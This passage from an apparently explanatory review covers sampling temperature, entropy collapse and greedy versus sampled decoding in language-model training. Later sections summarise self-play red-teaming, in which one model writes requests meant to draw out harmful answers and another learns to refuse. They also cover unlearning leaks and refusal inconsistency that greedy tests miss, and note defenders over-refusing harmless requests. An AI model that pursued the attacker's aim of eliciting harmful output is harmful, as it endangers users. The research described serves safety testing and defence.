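Sampling doesn't guarantee a useful group either. If each answer has a 0.1 chance of being correct, a group of eight contains at least one success $1 - 0.9^8 \approx 57\%$ of the time. The other 43% contain only failures and have no effect. The table shows how often a group contains both successes and failures.

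| Success rate per answer | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 8% | 15% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% |
| 50% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 57% | 81% |

A higher temperature makes the answers more varied, but it can also make each one less likely to be correct. If it cut the success rate from 10% to 5%, only 34% of groups of eight answers would contain a correct one.

### Entropy collapse

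During training, a model can quickly lose nearly all the variety in its answers, which researchers call *entropy collapse*. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The model's average entropy per token started at about 0.25, equivalent to a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 93% and 7%. It dropped sharply within the first 50 training steps and soon came close to zero.

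The collapse brings back the problem of identical answers. Suppose an answer has 500 tokens and the model chooses its top token with probability 0.999 each time. In about 2% of groups, all eight answers then consist entirely of top tokens and are therefore identical. If the probability rises to 0.9999, this happens in 67% of groups.

Xu and colleagues use an approximate formula for how one update changes the entropy at a single position:

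$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\;\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[A\,(1-\pi(a))^2\,\big(\log \pi(a) + H\big)\right]$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $A$ is the advantage and $H$ is the current entropy. The last factor is positive for tokens with a probability above $e^{-H}$, which is 78% when the entropy is 0.25. The direction of the change depends on both this factor and the advantage.

| Sampled token | In an answer better than the group's average | In an answer worse than the group's average |
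| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability above $e^{-H}$ | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Probability below $e^{-H}$ | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

Xu and colleagues found that updates lowering entropy outweighed those raising it, especially in the first 50 steps. This describes the collapse more than it explains it, because entropy can only fall if the decreases outweigh the increases. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) summarizes an earlier analysis that links the change in entropy to a covariance between the tokens' probabilities and their updates. If the tokens that the model already prefers also tend to appear in the better answers, training makes them even more likely.

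*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* also lists causes of entropy collapse that other researchers have proposed, including reusing old answers for several updates and early overconfidence at a few important decision points. Reuse can't be the whole explanation. Xu and colleagues compared ordinary GRPO, which made eight updates from each batch of answers, with a version that made only one, and entropy collapsed in almost the same way in both.

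Some loss of entropy also follows from the objective. GRPO rewards correct answers but gives no extra reward for finding several different ones, so a model that always gave the same correct answer would get a perfect score. The danger is that the model converges on its answers before it has found good ones.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training failures, describes a more extreme collapse. The entropy of a model that was supposed to write multi-line code edits fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in 30 steps, and the model ended up writing about four tokens. The guide attributes this to all-or-nothing rewards on a task that the model almost never solved. But when every attempt in a group fails, the advantages are all zero and the group doesn't push the policy in any direction, so something else must have driven the collapse, such as the few groups with mixed rewards.

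Rewarding certainty can also cause a collapse. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO with four methods that reward a model for being confident instead of checking its code, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Between steps 10 and 100, the average answer under the four methods shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, while GRPO's answers still averaged about 5,300. One of the four methods reached 16.6% on a coding benchmark at step 30, ahead of GRPO's 15.4% at step 100, but the confidence-based methods then stopped improving or got worse. Another had fallen to 9.3% by step 200.

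In this experiment, entropy under GRPO fell only from 1.05 to 0.92 in 100 steps. GRPO therefore does not always cause the rapid collapse that Xu and colleagues saw, though the two experiments used different models and tasks. Jin and colleagues report that, under the confidence rewards, the temperature and the number of answers per question affected the speed of the collapse.

### Ways to keep the entropy up

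The oldest remedy is an entropy bonus like PPO's. It works less well for language models, which choose among many thousands of tokens, nearly all of them wrong at any given point. Xu and colleagues argue that the bonus raises entropy indiscriminately and can outweigh the reward. *STARE* (2026), which proposes its own remedy, adds that results depend heavily on the bonus's coefficient.

*Clip-higher* instead changes a limit inside GRPO. When GRPO makes several updates from one batch, it divides each token's current probability by its probability when the model sampled it. A token in a successful answer stops affecting the update once this ratio exceeds 1.2, and a token in a failed answer stops once it falls below 0.8. These symmetric limits restrain rare tokens more than common ones. A token with a probability of 1% can rise to only about 1.2% per batch, while a token at 90% can never reach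 the upper limit, because 1.2 × 90% is more than 100%.

Clip-higher raises the upper limit on the probability ratio to 1.28 and leaves the lower limit at 0.8. If a rare token reached the upper limit in ten batches in a row, its probability would rise from 1% to about 6% under the old limit and 12% under the new one. Xu and colleagues found that the updates cut off at the upper limit would mostly have raised entropy, while those cut off at the lower limit would mostly have lowered it. This explains why loosening only the upper limit helps. The method has no effect when there is only one update per batch, because every ratio is then 1.

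Xu and colleagues' own remedy, OPEFO, works in that case too. It adds up the estimated entropy increases in a batch, $U$, and the decreases, $D$, and calculates

$$\lambda = \frac{D - U}{D + U}$$

Xu and colleagues' method then multiplies the updates that raise entropy by $1+\lambda$ and the others by $1-\lambda$. If the decreases total 3 and the increases total 1, $\lambda$ is 0.5, and both totals become 1.5. They report that, across two base models and six mathematics benchmarks, their method had the best overall performance and the most stable entropy of the methods they compared. They don't claim that an exact balance is the best setting for every task.

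High entropy isn't a reliable sign of good training. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) compared six training objectives on models of two sizes and found that entropy didn't consistently predict which objective gave the most accurate reasoning. Tokens had higher entropy in failed answers than in successful ones, and the difference was statistically clear in 10 of 12 cases when answers to the same questions were compared. A drop in average entropy therefore doesn't show whether a model is making fewer confused attempts, which is harmless, or forgetting different ways to reach a correct answer, which may hurt later learning.

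According to *STARE*, raising the sampling temperature only delays the collapse. One reason is that training can change the scores that temperature divides. If training widens the differences between scores by 20%, sampling at temperature 1.2 gives the same probabilities as sampling at temperature 1 did before.

### Comparing fixed temperatures

Temperature can still affect how much the model learns before its entropy collapses. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, a report from Nvidia, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write code, sampling at temperatures of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. Lower temperatures kept the entropy steadier but led to less accurate code. They think higher temperatures help because training can sample only a few of the many possible programs for each problem.

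High temperatures also risked an "entropy explosion", the opposite of a collapse, in which the model's choices become increasingly random. Wang and colleagues show these results as training curves and don't identify a temperature that is both safe and best. They leave combining the benefits of high temperatures with stable entropy to future work.

The best temperature may also change within an answer. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) describes an annealing method that starts each answer at a high temperature and lowers it as the answer gets longer, for example from 1.2 to 0.1. In one of the paper's experiments, a majority vote over several of a model's continuations of a partly written answer was more accurate when the continuations branched off early than late. AlphaGo Zero also lowered its temperature partway through each self-play game.

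### Letting the model learn its temperature

A fixed schedule can't respond to the text that the model is writing. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Look Inward to Explore Outward*, added a small network, the *temperature policy*, that chooses the temperature as the model writes. At each token, it reads the model's internal state and first decides whether to change the temperature at all. If so, it draws a number $z$ between 0 and 1 from a distribution that it has learned and sets

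$$\tau = 0.6 + 0.9z$$

which keeps the temperature between 0.6 and 1.5. Training alternates between updating the language model with the recorded temperatures held fixed and updating the temperature policy with the recorded tokens held fixed. Both use GRPO with the same rewards, so temperatures that led to correct answers become more likely.

Zhou and colleagues trained two Qwen models on mathematics problems with eight answers per question. They compared their method, IntroLLM, with three fixed temperatures, Yang's annealing method, and TAMPO, which learns one temperature for each whole answer. In the table, accuracy is the average percentage of correct answers on six benchmarks. "Any of eight" is the percentage of problems the model solved at least once in eight attempts, averaged over three of the benchmarks.

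| Temperature | 1.7B model, accuracy | 1.7B model, any of eight | 4B model, accuracy | 4B model, any of eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 27.7 | 57.7 | 37.6 | 68.0 |
| 1.0 | 28.9 | 56.1 | 38.5 | 68.4 |
| 1.2 | 29.4 | 59.6 | 39.6 | 68.2 |
| Annealed from 1.2 to 0.1 | 29.4 | 59.7 | 39.7 | 68.8 |
| TAMPO | 28.3 | 59.4 | 38.8 | 69.2 |
| IntroLLM | 30.5 | 61.8 | 40.9 | 73.5 |

Higher fixed temperatures gave higher accuracy for both models, as in Nvidia's experiment. IntroLLM improved on the best fixed temperature by 1.1 percentage points for the smaller model and 1.3 for the larger one. The gains on the "any of eight" measure were larger, but two of its three benchmarks have only 30 and 40 problems. On the 30-problem benchmark, IntroLLM solved one more problem than the annealing method with the larger model.

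The comparison also mixes the effects of temperature in training and in testing, because each method used its own temperature rule for both. A model trained at 1.2 may do better than one trained at 0.6 because it explored more while learning, or because it gives more varied answers during the test. To separate these effects, researchers could test every trained model at the same set of temperatures.

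The temperatures that IntroLLM learned fit the idea that randomness helps most at real decisions. They were higher on harder problems and at words such as "assume" and "consider", and lower during calculations and final answers. Changing the temperature too often seemed to hurt. A version that drew a new temperature at every token did worse on average than IntroLLM with both models, and with the larger model it also did worse than choosing one temperature for the whole answer.

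### Temperature after training

Raising the temperature is one way to try to restore variety to a model that training has made almost deterministic. Tan, Parascandolo and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training*, tested this at temperatures of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, measuring how often a model solved a problem at least once in up to 16 attempts. Higher temperatures helped several older models but gave little or no benefit with newer models trained heavily by reinforcement, and sometimes made them worse. Within the Qwen3 family, the 4-billion-parameter "Instruct" model benefited from a higher temperature, while the "Thinking" model, which had more reinforcement training for reasoning, did not.

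In the Thinking model, the top token typically had more than 90% of the probability, and the top two together had more than 99%. The model's earlier layers were less certain, so when the model was unsure, Tan and colleagues combined those layers' predictions with the final layer's and sampled from the result. Across five models and six benchmarks, this raised average accuracy by 0.61 percentage points and the chance of solving a problem within 16 attempts by 1.03 points. These small gains suggest that the model still represents some alternatives that its final probabilities don't reflect.

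### When rollouts leave out unlikely tokens

Designers often combine temperature with a cut-off that excludes very unlikely tokens. *Top-k sampling* keeps only the $k$ most likely tokens, while *top-p sampling* keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, much as DeepNash did after dropping its unlikely moves. A cut-off keeps nonsense out of the training answers, but it can make the update inaccurate.

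Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. Top-p sampling with $p = 0.9$ keeps the first three and samples them with probabilities of about 0.526, 0.316 and 0.158. If the update then uses the original probabilities, it divides 0.50 by 0.526 and gets a ratio of 0.95. It treats the token as 5% less likely than when the model sampled it, although the policy hasn't changed. If the kept tokens together had less than 80% of the probability, the ratio would start below GRPO's lower limit, and tokens in failed answers would have no effect on the update.

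Reweighting can't fully correct this mismatch, because the fourth token had no chance of appearing.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a remedy called Keep Sampling Mask. During each rollout, the system records which tokens the cut-off removed at each position. In the update, it removes the same tokens from the current policy and rescales the remaining probabilities. The first token's probability is then 0.526 in both the rollout and the update, and the ratio is 1 until the policy itself changes. The report finds that top-p sampling with this mask helps the model keep its language consistent during training, but it gives no measurements of the effect.

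An earlier method, from *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022), also restricted the policy to top-p tokens, but it chose them using a copy of the policy that it updated only occasionally. Neither method gives the model direct evidence about the tokens that the cut-off removes, so a cut-off that is too strict has some of the drawbacks of greedy rollouts.

Changing the temperature can cause a similar mismatch if the update calculates probabilities at a different temperature from the rollout. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by saving the temperature at which each token was sampled and reusing it in the update.

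### Evidence on unfamiliar tasks

The temperature comparisons mostly measure accuracy on the kind of task the model trained on. Zhou and colleagues also tested their two mathematics-trained models on difficult science questions, broad knowledge and programming problems. With both models, IntroLLM had the highest score on all three tests. Its lead over the next best method ranged from 0.07 to 1.82 percentage points. On the 164 programming problems, the lead was three problems for the smaller model and one for the larger.

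This is weak evidence that a better choice of temperature helps in situations the model wasn't trained on. These tests included only one fixed temperature, 1.0, although 1.2 had been more accurate in mathematics. The science and programming questions were new to the models but weren't adversarial, so the results don't show whether training temperature makes a model harder to attack. Zhou and colleagues advise caution in safety-critical uses, because more exploration can produce more wrong or unsafe text where no program can reliably check it.

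### Training an attacker and a defender

Research on safety training tests robustness more directly. One model writes requests meant to draw out harmful answers, and another learns to answer safely. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a single language model for both roles. As attacker, the model rewrites an example request from a data set, and as defender, it responds. Half the examples are harmful and half are harmless, so the defender can't succeed by refusing everything. A separate model judges whether the request and the response are harmful and whether the response is a refusal.

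Liu and colleagues first describe a simplified zero-sum game in which a safe response scores at least 0, an unsafe one scores less than 0, and a refusal scores exactly 0. They prove that, at a Nash equilibrium, the defender responds safely to every request. If some request got an unsafe response, the attacker would send that request, and the defender could then do better by refusing. The guarantee depends on the judge being right and on training reaching an equilibrium.

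The defender doesn't need to be unpredictable in this game, because it reads the request before responding. The attacker does need variety, because the defender gets no practice against methods the attacker never uses, just as a learner gets none against moves a greedy opponent never plays. But an attacker that trains against a fixed defender has little reason to vary its requests once it finds a method that works.

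Liu and colleagues observed this when they trained an attacker against a fixed defender. Another language model sorted the attacks into 35 known tactics, and 86.3% used the same tactic, even though the attacks came from varied example requests. In self-play, no tactic made up more than 30% of the attacks. The effective number of tactics, which accounts for how evenly the attacker used them, was 4.6 in self-play and 1.9 against the fixed defender. The self-play attacks were also 17.8% more varied in meaning.

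The researchers then compared ways of training the defender. The table gives results for a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. The first three columns show the percentage of harmful requests in each test that got a harmful response, so lower is better. The last column shows general helpfulness, measured by how often a judge preferred the model's responses to those of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model.

| Training | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN | Helpfulness |
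| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 16.9 | 74.2 | 21.7 | 36.9 |
| Fixed attacks | 9.4 | 51.4 | 12.2 | 22.5 |
| Self-play | 5.4 | 27.2 | 4.0 | 21.0 |
| Self-play without private reasoning | 4.7 | 30.8 | 8.2 | 37.7 |
| Fixed attacks and ordinary examples | 12.2 | 50.5 | 10.4 | 35.5 |
| Self-play and ordinary examples | 8.0 | 37.2 | 10.6 | 38.1 |

Self-play made the model safer than training on fixed attacks in most of these comparisons. Adding ordinary examples of helpful answers restored the helpfulness both methods had lost, but removed some of the safety gained by self-play. With those examples, the two methods did about equally well on the DAN test.

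The results don't show that variety itself caused the improvement, because self-play also adapts the attacks to the defender's current weaknesses and gives the model about 50% more training examples. The version without private reasoning, in which neither role could plan before writing, produced the least varied attacks, yet in the table it protected the 14-billion-parameter model about as well as ordinary self-play did. With the Llama models, its main problem was that the defender refused too many harmless requests.

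Liu and colleagues also tested the final models against three automated methods that adapt their attacks to the model's responses. For the 14-billion-parameter model, self-play with ordinary examples cut one method's success rate from 21.8% to 10.8% and another's from 17.0% to 10.5%. The third, which plans an attack over a whole conversation, still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%, so the defender was far from the equilibrium in the proof. These tests compared the final model with the original one, not with a model trained on fixed attacks, so they don't show how much of the added protection came from self-play. Liu and colleagues also didn't compare sampling temperatures for either role in their training variants.

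## Does robustness survive a change of action rule after training?

A designer who trains a policy by sampling and then deploys it greedily assumes it will keep the qualities it had in training. This assumption is more plausible in tasks without an adapting opponent, because greedy selection can ruin a mixed strategy, as matching pennies showed. Developers of language models often make the reverse assumption when they test a model with greedy decoding and deploy it with sampling.

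### Removing the noise from a control policy

When actions are continuous, a policy often consists of a deterministic rule plus noise. In situation $s$, the agent takes the action $\mu_\theta(s) + \varepsilon$, where $\mu_\theta$ is the rule and $\varepsilon$ is noise drawn anew at every step. In *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*, Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a designer trains such a policy and then switches off the noise.

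Let $J_A(\theta)$ be the policy's average return with the noise and $J_D(\theta)$ its average return without it. Each action has $d$ dimensions, such as one for each motor, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in each. The theory assumes that small changes to the actions have small effects on the return. If every action in a rollout shifts by a distance of at most $\delta$, the average return changes by at most $L\delta$, where $L$ is a constant that depends on the task. The average size of the noise is at most $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$, so

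$$|J_D(\theta) - J_A(\theta)| \le L\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$$

With $L = 10$, four motors and noise of 0.1, for example, the two returns differ by at most 2.

Montenegro and colleagues also limit how much a designer loses by training with noise instead of directly optimizing the noise-free return. Adding noise to the best noise-free policy costs it at most $L\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$. Ideal training with noise finds a policy $\theta_A^*$ that does at least as well under noise as that one. Removing the noise from $\theta_A^*$ costs at most another $L\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$. If $J_D^*$ is the best possible noise-free return, then

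$$J_D^* - J_D(\theta_A^*) \le 2L\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$$

They also construct a task where the loss is at least $0.28L\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$, so no general upper bound on the loss can shrink faster than linearly with the noise $\sigma$.

A small example shows where the loss comes from. Suppose an action of exactly 0 earns 10 points and the score falls by 20 points per unit of distance from 0, except that any action close to 3 earns 8 points. If the noise in training adds or subtracts 0.2, aiming at 0 earns 6 points on average and aiming at 3 earns 8. The policy therefore learns to aim at 3, and it earns 8 points when deployed without noise, although aiming at 0 would then earn 10. If the training noise is only 0.05, aiming at 0 earns 9 points on average, so the policy learns to aim at 0 and earns the full 10 when deployed.

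If a worn motor later misses its target by 0.2, though, the policy that aims at 3 still earns 8 points, while the one that aims at 0 drops to 6. Training with more noise made the policy that aims at 3 tolerate errors in its actions, and it keeps this tolerance after the designer removes the noise.

With very little noise in training, the agent learns more slowly and can get stuck on poor policies. In the researchers' bounds, halving the noise multiplies the number of rollouts needed for a given accuracy by between 4 and 16, depending on how smooth the task is. They tested noise variances of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 on three simulated robots, Swimmer, Hopper and HalfCheetah. The gap between sampled and noise-free returns grew with the noise. The best deployed policy came from an intermediate variance, 1 for Swimmer and 10 for the other two.

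They also tried drawing noise once per rollout and adding it to the policy's parameters, so that the agent acts deterministically within each rollout. For Swimmer, this worked better than adding noise to the actions, but it worked worse for the other two robots. All these policies were linear and were tested under the training conditions.

### Sampled and greedy play in Atari games

The theory doesn't cover video games with separate actions such as "left" and "fire", because switching from one to another isn't a small change. In *Stochastic Policies, Deterministic Minds*, Jang, Yang and Choi (2025) measured the effect of the action rule in eight Atari games. They trained five PPO agents per game for ten million steps each, then tested each agent under eleven action rules, with 100 episodes per rule.

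Using the same trained agents throughout isolates the effect of the action rule. However, the study used only five agents per game and pooled their results in the tables, so one or two unusual agents could produce a difference. The researchers also picked the best of the eleven rules in each game from the same episodes that they used to report its score. This favours the ten alternatives to greedy selection, since one of them may score highest by luck.

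Comparing greedy selection with sampling at temperature 1, the rule used in training, avoids this selection problem. The table gives average scores.

| Game | Greedy | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alien | 1,008 | 984 | 1,106 | 1,056 |
| Boxing | 98.2 | 98.1 | 98.0 | 96.6 |
| Breakout | 154 | 198 | 242 | 205 |
| Enduro | 775 | 787 | 780 | 678 |
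| Freeway | 21.4 | 21.4 | 21.4 | 22.0 |
| Kung Fu Master | 22,803 | 31,318 | 19,290 | 13,740 |
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Qbert | 3,894 | 3,778 | 3,440 | 2,405 |

Jang and colleagues report that some amount of randomness beat greedy selection in five of the eight games. But greedy selection has a higher average than sampling at temperature 1 in five games. Its largest leads are in Kung Fu Master and Qbert, where it scores over 60% more. Sampling at temperature 1 scores 33% more in Breakout. Some other differences, such as those in Pong and Freeway, are tiny.

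In Kung Fu Master, temperature 0.1 did much better than both greedy selection and temperature 1. The policy's average entropy at temperature 0.1 was 0.21, about the same as for a choice between two actions with probabilities of 95% and 5%. Jang and colleagues suggest that a little randomness helps an agent escape repetitive loops or cope with different situations that look the same on screen. They didn't test this, but it resembles Keshari's explanation of why greedy agents did so badly in miner.

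The paper's abstract also says that randomness makes play less stable, and cites a rise in Pong's *coefficient of variation* (the standard deviation of the game scores divided by their average) from 0 to 2.90. The 2.90 comes from an artificial rule that drops the two lowest-scoring actions and makes the probabilities of the rest proportional to their shifted scores. The average game score under this rule was only 2.8, and dividing by such a small number inflates the coefficient. With ordinary sampling at temperature 1, the coefficient was 0.03.

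Jang and colleagues blame the lower scores under sampling on the agent's value network, which estimates the return from each situation. They found that unlikely actions often led to worse results than the network had predicted, and concluded that its estimates were too high. But the network predicts the average result over all of the policy's actions, so a worse-than-average action should lead to a worse result than predicted even if the network is perfectly accurate. PPO also doesn't use this network to choose actions after training. A simpler explanation for the lower scores is that many of the unlikely actions are bad.

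### Why greedy selection discards alternative routes

Scores in familiar games don't show whether a policy can cope with an obstacle. The robot in the earlier example learned, by maximum entropy training, to go left in 43% of runs and to take each of two slightly worse routes on the right in about 29%. If it acts greedily, it always turns right, because the two right-hand routes have a combined probability of 57%. It then always takes whichever of them has the slightly higher learned score, and never uses the other two routes. It earns 9.8 points per run, less than an agent trained without the entropy bonus.

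If an obstacle is equally likely to block any one of the three routes, the greedy and sampling robots both have a two-thirds chance of success on the first attempt. If they get three attempts and remember nothing between them, the greedy robot still fails a third of the time because it repeats the same route, while the sampling robot fails all three attempts only about 4% of the time. Sampling helps here because the robot can try again, so it would add little in a task where the first failure is final. The greedy robot's trained network still contains the alternative routes, and a designer can recover them by switching back to sampling.

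With continuous actions, taking the mean action can be worse than simply dropping alternatives. If a policy steers around an obstacle by choosing −1 or +1 with equal probability, its mean action is 0, which leads straight into the obstacle. Many policies avoid this problem because their action distribution has only one peak, but such a distribution can't represent both routes in the same situation.

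A policy can remain robust under greedy selection when its robustness comes from the actions it prefers rather than from the variety of its actions, as it did for the pendulum policies of Massiani and colleagues.

### Testing language models under both rules

In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) checked whether their greedy test results would hold under sampling. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems in three ways. The first was GRPO with known correct answers. The second, INTUITOR, rewarded the model only for being confident. The third, their own multi-reward method, combined rewards for confidence and for agreement between the model's answers, and restrained the updates most likely to reduce entropy.

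After 240 training steps, INTUITOR scored 0% on all four test sets with greedy decoding. Sampling at temperature 1 produced no correct answers either, which ruled out the possibility that the model still produced them but gave wrong answers a higher probability. On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, all 10,552 sampled answers (eight per problem) were wrong. The model also scored 0% on the other three sets, with up to 32 attempts per problem.

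The table gives the results for the two methods that didn't collapse. "Any" is the percentage of problems with at least one correct answer among 8 samples for GSM8K, 16 for MATH500 and 32 for each year of AIME, a mathematics competition.

| Test | GRPO, greedy | GRPO, sampled average | GRPO, any | Multi-reward, greedy | Multi-reward, sampled average | Multi-reward, any |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
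| GSM8K | 91.7 | 89.1 | 97.4 | 91.5 | 89.9 | 96.7 |
| MATH500 | 74.2 | 72.0 | 90.6 | 73.4 | 71.6 | 88.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 14.2 | 40.0 | 6.7 | 9.1 | 36.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 10.0 | 4.6 | 30.0 | 6.7 | 6.3 | 30.0 |

The two methods stayed close under both rules. GRPO had the higher greedy score on every test, but under sampling the multi-reward method moved slightly ahead on GSM8K and AIME 2025. These changes of order mean little because each method had only one training run, and each AIME test has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.

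On the two larger tests, sampling lowered the average score by only about two percentage points, so greedy decoding was a good guide to these models' average accuracy. It was a much poorer guide to the range of their answers. On AIME 2024, for example, the model trained with GRPO solved 13.3% of problems with greedy decoding but 40% at least once in 32 sampled attempts.

### Faults that greedy tests miss

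Harmful answers can hide from a greedy test in the same way as correct ones. Suppose a model gives a faulty answer to some prompt with probability $p$ each time it samples. The chance that the fault appears at least once in $k$ independent samples is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each sample has a probability $p = 0.01$ of giving the faulty answer, the chance of seeing it at least once in $k = 100$ independent samples is $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$. If greedy decoding produces a different answer, a greedy test never shows the faulty one, however often it is repeated.

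| Probability per sample | 1 sample | 10 samples | 100 samples | 1,000 samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A tester needs 299 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs 1% of the time. If 100 samples show no fault, its probability could still be as high as about 3%, because a fault that common would not appear in 100 samples about 5% of the time.

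Greedy decoding can miss even a fairly common answer, because it takes the most likely token at each step. *Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models* (Yao, 2026) describes it as a chain of local decisions, in which failing at a single step loses the whole text. Suppose two answers of ten tokens each have a total probability of 10%. In one, every token has a probability of about 79%, so greedy decoding always produces this answer. In the other, nine tokens are certain once the model reaches them, but one has a probability of 10% and another token is more likely at that step. Greedy decoding never produces this second answer, although sampling produces both equally often.

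In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) found faults of this kind in *unlearning*, which is meant to make a trained model forget particular material, such as private or copyrighted text. Many models appeared to have forgotten the material under greedy decoding but reproduced it when sampled. Once a model had sampled the first token of the material, the tokens after it often became very likely.

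To estimate the chance of at least one such answer in $k$ samples, they draw a larger number of samples, $n$, and count the $c$ samples that reveal the material. The estimate is the chance that $k$ samples picked from the $n$ include at least one of these:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If 2 of 200 samples reveal the material, for example, the estimated chance that at least one of 64 samples reveals it is 54%. Across three benchmarks, measured leakage rose sharply with the number of samples for almost all existing methods. The ranking of the methods mostly stayed the same as under greedy decoding. Greedy tests could therefore show which method was better while badly underestimating how much each one leaked.

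A model can produce the right answer once in many samples without remembering it. In one example, three models that had been through unlearning were asked which bus route had replaced route 666, and all three gave the correct answer, 669, within 64 samples. So did a comparison model retrained without the material. A fair test has to compare the leakage with what a retrained model produces by chance.

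Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose sampling during training as a remedy. In each round of unlearning, they sample several answers from the current model and add the most revealing ones to the material it must forget. On one benchmark, this reduced leakage to almost zero, even with 128 samples. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, had earlier found that greedy tests falsely indicated success in both unlearning and alignment.

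### How refusals vary between samples

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how consistently four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters refused 876 harmful requests. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A separate language model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full help. For each temperature, the table shows the percentage of requests whose five answers didn't all get the same label.

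| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | 5.1 | 9.2 | 12.0 | 4.9 |
| 0.3 | 12.7 | 15.4 | 17.6 | 9.9 |
| 0.7 | 17.2 | 20.1 | 18.6 | 11.3 |
| 1 | 23.6 | 22.8 | 18.4 | 12.6 |

Greedy answers should be identical for every seed, but they often weren't. All five greedy answers matched exactly on 73.4% of requests for Llama and 17.6% for Qwen 2.5. Larsen thinks the likely cause is rounding on graphics processors, which can change the top token when two are nearly tied. The labelling model was also inconsistent. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical greedy answers on 154 requests, but the labels differed on nine of those requests, so part of the variation in the table comes from the labelling.

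Many of the changes were between refusal and partial help. On average, 24.9% of requests got more than one label across all 20 answers. This fell to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial help as refusal, and to 17.8% when he counted it as full help. In a closer analysis of Llama, requests for copyrighted text were by far the least consistent group, which suggests that the model often didn't reliably distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

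Answers also weren't more harmful on average when they varied more. The rate of full help was lowest (3.0%) at temperature 1, though Larsen warns that the answers may simply have been less coherent.

For Llama, a single greedy answer matched the most common label among the five greedy answers 98.7% of the time. At temperature 1, a single answer matched the most common label at that temperature 90.3% of the time. Greedy tests therefore give consistent results, but the 98.7% figure doesn't measure how often those results match what users get if the developer deploys the model at temperature 1.

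The most common label can also hide the result that matters. If a model refuses a request four times and helps once, its most common label is a refusal, although it helped in 20% of the samples. Five samples also have only about a 5% chance of revealing a fault that occurs 1% of the time, so tests of this size mostly find more frequent failures.
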